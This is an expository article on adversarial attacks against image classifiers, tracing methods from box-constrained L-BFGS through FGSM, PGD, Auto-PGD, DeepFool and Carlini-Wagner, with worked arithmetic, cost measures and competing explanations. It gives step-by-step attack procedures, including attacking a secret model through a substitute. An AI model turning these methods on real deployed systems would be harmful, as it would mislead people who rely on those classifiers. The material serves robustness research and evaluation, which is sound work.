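# Adversarial attacks: how they became cheaper to compute and how they were carried over to physical objects

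## What an adversarial attack computes and how its cost is counted

An adversarial attack alters the input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that names the object in it, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice.

People attacked learned classifiers before neural networks dominated image recognition. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes early work on spam filters, which a sender could get past by adding "good words" to a message. For image recognition, the starting point was *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a small, calculated change could make a leading image classifier mislabel every picture tested. The method was slow,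 required full access to the network and changed only a digital file. Later researchers reduced the computation and access required, and found changes that still work when a camera photographs a printed page or a solid object.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In an ordinary 8-bit file, each number runs from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers, written x.

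An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the label.

The Weights & Biases tutorial *An Introduction to Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* runs a photograph of a pig through ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). The network assigns a probability of 0.99968 to "hog", 0.00032 to "wild boar" and about one in ten million to "piggy bank".

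The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with one correct label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that label. For the pig image with the label "hog", the loss is about 0.0003. The same output would have a loss of about 8.1 if the correct label were "wild boar" and about 16.1 if it were "piggy bank".

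Training adjusts a network's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to minimise the loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to maximise the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes training and attacks in these terms.

Both rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is another list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the photograph. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the number for the red value of a pixel on the pig's ear is positive, adding a little red there raises the loss, and if it is negative, removing a little red does. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, computes the whole list at once. Mądry and colleagues show the result for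 another picture of a pig, which the network labels an airliner after they add noise that the eye cannot see.

### Two versions of the problem

An attacker wants a large error and a small change, but can improve one only by worsening the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, classifies attacks by whether the attacker fixes the error or the size of the change in advance. In the notation used here, δ is the perturbation (the list of changes), ‖δ‖ is its size, y is the correct label and C(x) is the network's label.

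> **Fixed budget:** choose δ to maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

> **Minimum norm:** choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both cases, every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The limit ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget.

The fixed-budget problem is easier to compute, because the loss has a gradient wherever the attack needs one and the budget is a simple limit. But solving it doesn't guarantee an error, since the loss can rise a long way without changing the label. The minimum-norm problem also shows how far each image is from an error, but it is harder to compute because it requires the label to change. The label stays the same over a whole region and then flips, so it has no useful gradient.

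One can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it with different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD, a widely used fixed-budget attack, and it matched or outperformed most attacks designed to find minimum perturbations.

### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures, all from the family of L<sub>p</sub> norms, cover most of the literature:

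- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ at all.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

They rank perturbations very differently, as two changes to the 224 × 224 photograph show.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value in one pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
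| Every value moves by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

A common budget is ε = 8/255 under the L∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since nothing is darker than 0. Such attacks are strong because they can change every value in the picture at once. On some ImageNet pictures, a much smaller budget is enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caused errors in the Inception v3 network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a budget of 1/255.

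Li and colleagues give a practical reason why L∞ is popular. A limit per pixel means the same thing at any resolution, whereas L2 distance grows with the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these norms measures what a person would notice, and they decline to pick a best one. A picture rotated by a few degrees is a large L2 distance from the original but looks harmless, and patterns made for physical objects are often plainly visible. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the norm and budget used to measure it.

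### Goals, access and transfer

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and minimises loss(x + δ, t), so that the model labels the pig an airliner rather than just anything other than a pig. An untargeted attack amounts to trying every wrong label and keeping the one that takes the smallest change to reach, so it needs a smaller change, but the resulting error may be less useful to the attacker. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other.

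In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Testing against white-box attacks is useful even for commercial systems, whose parameters outsiders rarely have, because it shows the worst case, as Wiyatno and colleagues note. Keeping the parameters secret also protects a system less than it seems to, because an attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and use the result against the target.

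An attacker can attack a model they own, called the surrogate, in place of the target. This works because of transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model can also succeed on another.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose an attack has produced, for each test image, a successful perturbation of size d. Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate at budget ε as the share of images for which d ≤ ε, and robust accuracy as the remainder:

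> robust accuracy(ε) = 1 − attack success rate(ε)

An image that the model mislabels without any perturbation counts as d = 0. If the model mislabels 50 of 1,000 unperturbed test images, and an attack finds perturbations within 8/255 that make it mislabel another 550, the attack success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A successful perturbation proves that the model can fail on that image, but an attack may find none because its search was poor. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

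### What an attack costs

The resource an attack uses most directly is computation, usually counted in passes. A forward pass runs the image through the network to get its output, and a backward pass works back from the loss to the gradient. Most attacks repeat a cycle of one forward and one backward pass, so the cap of 2,000 passes that Cinà and colleagues imposed allows about 1,000 steps. Counting steps alone can mislead, because some attacks restart from several random points or run a further search inside each step. Counting seconds is worse, because times can differ widely even when the number of passes is about the same. Two closely related attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 282 seconds and the other, run in a different software library, took 692.

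When the model runs on somebody else's server, the attacker cannot make backward passes at all, and the relevant unit becomes the query, one use of the target model. The owner can charge for queries, ration them or notice a suspicious run of them. (In *AttackBench* the word "query" covers forward and backward passes alike, which is broader than its usual sense in work on black-box attacks.)

Besides computing power, an attacker may need to know the model's parameters, its architecture, some of its training data or the details of a defence. This information can be harder to obtain than the computing power.

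Human effort is the hardest to quantify, but *AttackBench* provides some evidence of it. An attack scores 100% if it matches, on every image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in another library scored about 26%. That version made five random starts by default instead of one and used up its passes. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for a different library, and the two had different default loss functions. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors. Someone who runs a downloaded attack unchanged could easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack is just weak.

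### The first method: box-constrained L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues set themselves the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest perturbation r, measured by the L2 norm, for which the network f returns l. The condition on the label made an exact solution impractical, so they moved it into a penalty:

> minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

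The method is white-box. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the output towards the wrong label. The constant c balances the two terms, and nobody knows the right value in advance.

1. Choose a trial value of c.
2. Minimise the expression with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and picks each step accordingly. The "box constraint" keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.
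3. Check whether the network now returns l.
4. If it does, raise c to demand a smaller change. If it does not, lower c. Then run the whole minimisation again.
5. Once one value of c has succeeded and a larger one has failed, keep halving the gap between them, and retain the smallest perturbation that worked.

(The paper itself asks for the smallest c that succeeds. That fits only if c multiplies the loss. With c attached to |r|, as in the formula, the smallest perturbation goes with the largest c that still succeeds.)

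The procedure would find the true minimum of a convex function, which has a single valley. Neural networks are not convex, so the procedure only approximates the minimum, and a smaller perturbation may exist.

The approximation was good enough to make AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classify a variety of randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps. Random noise was much less effective than the search. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations found by the search with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits barely readable.

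The same paper reports the first measurements of transfer between such networks, and they are more modest than its claim that a "relatively large fraction" of examples carry over. Szegedy's group made minimal perturbations for one small MNIST network and tested them on two others. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half of the data, mislabelled 26.2% of them. A network of the same shape, trained on the other half, mislabelled 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43% respectively. Perturbations therefore transfer much better when they are larger than the minimum needed to make the original network err.

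The method required a lot of computation, mostly because of the search over c. Each trial value requires a separate, complete optimisation. If each optimisation takes 100 steps and the search tries ten values, attacking one image with one target label takes at least 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, and changing the target means starting over. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, a later method, found slightly smaller perturbations more than 30 times faster.

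The amount of computation an attack required mattered most to people who wanted to defend networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, constantly replacing part of the pool with new ones, and got its test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a carefully tuned conventional method. New examples were needed because each one exploits the parameters the network had when the example was computed, and training keeps changing those parameters. This was impractical for large networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the difficulty to "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop", and their own attack replaced the search with a single gradient step.

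## The fast gradient sign method: one gradient step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* addresses the fixed-budget problem under the L∞ norm, where the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the loss with a simpler function they could maximise exactly.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image, with one entry for each of the picture's n values. For small changes, the loss is close to a linear function:

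> loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Under the L∞ norm, the limit on one value doesn't depend on what happens to the others, so each term can be maximised separately. If an entry of g is positive, the best change is +ε, and if it is negative, the best change is −ε. The solution is therefore

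> δ = ε · sign(g)

where "sign" turns each positive entry into +1, each negative entry into −1 and leaves zeros alone. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

Suppose a picture had only three values, with g = (0.5, −0.002, 0.03) and ε = 0.01. The perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.002 + 0.03) = 0.00532. The second value adds almost nothing to this rise but still moves by the full 0.01, because ε limits each value separately. An L2 limit applies to all the changes together, and the best step is then proportional to the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive both steps from the same expansion.

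The attack takes three steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run one backward pass to get g.
3. Add ε · sign(g) to the image, and cut off any value that falls below 0 or rises above 1.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas the example L-BFGS search in the previous section took at least 1,000 of each. But FGSM is less precise, because it moves nearly every value by the full ε even when a much smaller change would be enough. This coarseness later proved useful for printed pictures.

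### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes depending on whether the sum is positive. Let some of the weights be 0.001 and the rest −0.001, and let ε be 1/255.

If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions push the same way:

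> 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The expected movement is zero, and its standard deviation is

> √150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The aligned perturbation is about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as effective as the random one, even though both change every value by the same amount and would look equally faint. This is why random noise did so little damage in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

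Adding 0.59 to the score changes the label only if the score was less than 0.59 below zero. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of −0.3 gives the positive class a probability of 43%, and adding 0.59 raises it to 57%. With a budget of 8/255, the score moves by 4.7, which would raise a probability of 12% to 94%.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow's group tested the method on small networks of the time. In the table, confidence is the average probability that the model assigned to its wrong answers. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

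| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is large, at about 64 of the 255 steps. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits, because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values, not to the usual scale from 0 to 1. Those values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither budget is directly comparable with the 8/255 used in later work.

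On a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more, because the model is linear and the direction that raises the loss is the same everywhere.

### The linearity explanation

Before this paper, researchers usually guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had compared them to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one. On this view, tiny pockets of error would surround a test image, but ordinary data would almost never fall in them.

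*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues for the opposite cause, near-linearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and the arithmetic above applies to any nearly linear function of many inputs. The success of FGSM supports this explanation, since the method would fail if the loss curved sharply within the budget. When Goodfellow's group moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network followed almost straight segments. The wrong labels also held over long stretches of the line, whereas they would have kept changing if adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets.

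The explanation also gives a reason for transfer. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier fitted to the same data, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow's group made examples for a maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, a much less linear model that is confident only near a learned point. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

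Later theory supports part of the argument. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step can flip the output of certain two-layer networks with random weights. For an input with d values, the step's L2 length is roughly 1/√d of the input's, or about 1/388 for the photograph above. These networks are untrained, so at least some of the vulnerability doesn't come from training.

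### Objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the claim about dimension. Adding inputs increases the perturbation's effect, but it can also increase the original score. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

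They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not sufficient to produce them. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. Following its gradient from a picture in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, by which point a person would change the label too.

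Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the dimension argument but corrected how fast the effect grows. In the worked example, the weights stayed at 0.001 regardless of the number of inputs. In practice, engineers set a unit's starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs, to keep its output at a steady size. Quadrupling the number of pixels would then halve the weights, so the aligned effect would double instead of quadrupling. The group proved this square-root growth for a wide class of untrained networks. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side and found the same growth in the gradients, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

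This seems to contradict the MNIST result, since both groups enlarged small pictures. The results probably differ because the groups used different classifiers. Tanay and Griffin used a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong penalties on the gradient weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. More inputs make a model more vulnerable only if training leaves its sensitivity spread across them.

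In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, natural pictures occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. A boundary can separate two classes correctly on the sheet but be tilted so that it lies close to the sheet. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. This explains how a classifier can be both accurate and vulnerable, and it means that a flat boundary can be vulnerable but need not be.

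Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise another objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If networks were nearly linear, attacks that take many gradient steps should gain little over FGSM, but they do much better. The size of the perturbation budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Simon-Gabriel's group found that gradient size closely predicted vulnerability, but they tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than 1/255. A loss can be almost linear over that distance and still curve substantially over 8/255.

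### Features that predict the label but are easy to flip

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that these patterns really do predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

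> **Useful:** the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.

A feature f is **robustly useful** if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image.

A non-robust feature is useful for prediction but stops being useful when an adversary perturbs the input. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that improves its predictions, so it doesn't discourage the use of non-robust ones.

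The main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. The group took each training picture, say of a dog, chose another class at random, say "cat", and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network labelled it a cat. They then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It could recognise real cats only because the perturbations contained patterns that real cats share.

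The perturbation in this design might also slightly alter features that people can see, and the network could learn from those instead. In a second version, the group gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so every perturbed dog was labelled a cat. Visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do badly on normal pictures. The network trained on this second version still scored 43.7% on normal pictures.

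This is the best evidence that many adversarial perturbations are not just accidents of one network. It is also compatible with much of the linear account, because the features explain the gradient's direction and the sum over many inputs explains why a small step in that direction is enough. It gives a more specific reason for transfer too, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network.

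Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim to have found the only cause. They cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind. Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that they helped little in training without labels, and regard them as shortcuts specific to labelled training. But *Natural Jammers* (2026) links the features to mistakes that standard networks make, and robust ones avoid, on unaltered photographs.

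Two recent theories offer other explanations for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the interference adds up. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, but nobody can yet control the overlap in a full-sized network to test whether it is the cause there. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard ImageNet network, this set has over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures of one class, so almost any image lies near it. Both groups say that researchers have not agreed on the cause.

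### Where one step fails

FGSM uses the slope at the original image to predict the loss at the far end of the step. Suppose that, for a two-class model, the loss after moving t/255 in the FGSM direction is

> loss(t) = 0.2 + 0.3t − 0.035t²

The label changes when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the probability of the correct class is then below 50%. With a budget of 8/255, extrapolating from the initial slope gives a loss of 2.6, but the true loss at t = 8 is 0.36 and the label stays correct. At t = 4 the loss is 0.84 and the model is wrong. FGSM misses this adversarial example at half the budget because it takes the whole budget in one step.

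The slope can also point the wrong way, for example after adversarial training with one-step attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plots the loss of networks trained this way and finds sharp bends around the data points, so a step along the local gradient produces a picture that does not fool the network. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one of these surfaces, on which the gradient points towards smaller changes although the loss is highest at larger ones. This is a case of gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. In an extreme case, the softmax output is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, and FGSM returns the picture unchanged.

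*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes many small gradient steps.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Network trained on one-step attacks of size 16/255 | 70.5 | 57.0 | 3.0 |

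Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the defence had doubled robust accuracy, when nearly all the images remained vulnerable. The undefended network keeps 28% accuracy under FGSM, so the method can miss many adversarial examples even when there is no defence.

A partial remedy is to move away from the original image before computing the gradient. In the version that Wiyatno and colleagues call R+FGSM, the attacker first moves every value up or down at random by α, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes an FGSM step of size ε − α. The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one forward and one backward pass. The random move can escape a sharp bend in the loss close to the image, but the FGSM step is a single straight step and can still overshoot. Following a curved loss requires recomputing the gradient along the way, with another forward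 and backward pass each time.

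## Iterative attacks: smaller perturbations from more computation

An iterative attack takes many small steps instead of one large one and recomputes the gradient before each step. The extra gradient computations let the attacker reach a higher loss within the same perturbation budget or succeed with a smaller perturbation.

### The basic iterative method

The simplest iterative attack is FGSM repeated. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, named it the basic iterative method. With gₜ for the gradient of the loss at the current picture xₜ, and α for the step size, the attack starts at the original picture x and repeats

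> xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

If a value differs from the original by more than ε, the clip function reduces the difference to ε. It also keeps every value within the valid range. The total change to any value therefore stays within ε, however many steps the attack takes.

Kurakin and his co-authors moved each pixel value by 1/255 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the perturbation budget in units of 1/255. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16.

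The curved loss at the end of the previous section, 0.2 + 0.3t − 0.035t², shows the benefit of taking small steps. FGSM jumped straight to t = 8, where the model is right again. The iterative attack moves one unit at a time, and at t = 3 the loss is 0.785 and the label is wrong. It continues to t = 5, where the slope is negative, then alternates between 4 and 5, on either side of the peak at about 4.3.

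Kurakin's group compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest values of ε, but raising ε then made little difference until it reached 32/255. Accuracy fell almost to zero only near 128/255, where people can't recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM did when ε was below 48/255, and it left the pictures recognisable.

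The group also ran a targeted version that pushed each picture towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This attack made the network mislabel most pictures even when the perturbations were kept fairly small.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Their version begins at a random point:

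1. **Start.** Pick a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. **Step.** Run one forward and one backward pass, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. **Project.** If the result lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside.
4. **Repeat** the step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. **Restart** from a new random point. The attack succeeds on a picture if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

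In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where Π stands for the projection. Under the L∞ norm, Π is the clipping that Kurakin's group used. Under the L2 norm, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε, so a perturbation of length 1.5 with a budget of 1 gets multiplied by two thirds.

Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equally high, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks.

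Even so, restarts changed the scores. The table shows the accuracy of an MNIST network that the group had trained to resist PGD, at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Passes per picture | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

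The error rate rises from 6.8% under the 80-pass attack to 10.7% under the 4,000-pass attack. A slightly higher peak in the loss is enough to flip the label of a picture that the network already nearly misclassified. On a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, also recommend restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation, so they begin each restart half as far from the original input as the closest adversarial example found so far.

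### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size automatically

The user of PGD must choose α. If α is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across a peak, as it did between t = 4 and t = 5. If α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before it reaches the peak. The best value depends on the network, the budget and the number of steps, so a careless choice can make a weak network look robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, replaced the fixed step size α with one that adapts during the attack. Their attack, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if too few of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found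 so far. The user sets only the number of steps, and the checks are spaced according to that number, so a short run moves to small steps sooner.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at several fixed step sizes. The fixed-step attacks stopped improving early, while APGD kept finding higher losses and generally ended with lower robust accuracy. This is evidence against the conjecture of Mądry's group, at least in practice, because APGD also uses only gradients. Fixed-step PGD may repeatedly end at similar losses because its steps are too large to raise the loss further.

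### DeepFool: the distance to a linearised boundary

APGD still works within a fixed budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) addressed the minimum-norm problem of finding the smallest change that produces an error.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this problem has an exact solution. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with the sign of f(x) deciding the class. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way there is straight along w:

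> distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖
>
> δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, the distance is 1/5 = 0.2 and the perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16). Adding it to x lowers f from 1 to 0.

A neural network is not linear and usually has more than two classes, so DeepFool repeats the calculation on a linear approximation:

1. At the current picture, compute every class's score and the gradient of each score.
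2. For each wrong class, divide its gap in score from the original class by the length of the difference between the two gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Move to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the label hasn't changed, recompute everything at the new point and repeat.

The last point often lies on the boundary, so the attacker multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. But each round needs a separate gradient for every class considered, so it can take much more computation than a step of PGD. The method is also greedy and may miss a closer boundary.

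On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per picture and FGSM took 80. DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the picture's L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage in perturbation size, because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and the researchers used one FGSM perturbation size for all pictures, large enough to fool 90% of them. Under L∞, on four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller than FGSM's.

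### Carlini and Wagner: a better penalty

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty approach of the original L-BFGS attack. For a target label t, their L2 attack looks for a picture x′ that solves

> minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where f is small when the network returns t. They changed how the attack keeps pixel values valid and how it measures success.

To keep values between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as

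> x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimised w instead. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is valid for any w. The attacker can then use Adam, a fast optimiser common in training networks that has no built-in way to handle limits on pixel values. Putting simple clipping inside the formula creates a trap. Once a value has gone past the limit, its gradient is zero, and the optimiser can't tell that it should come back.

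To measure success, they compared logits, the scores before softmax:

> f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

If the logit for "hog" is 9 and the logit for the target "airliner" is 4, then f is 5, and the optimiser tries to reduce the gap. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the two logits are equal, and the optimiser can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, the logit for "airliner" must lead by κ, which makes the error more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

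Logits suit this formula because one constant c has to balance distance and error throughout the search. As a picture is changed into its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so the gradient of f stays about the same size. The target's probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. With a loss based on that probability, c has to be very large for the search to start (about a million on average), and the loss later far outweighs the distance term. On MNIST, three losses based on raw probabilities produced an adversarial example for only about half of the randomly chosen targets, while the logit difference succeeded every time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference.

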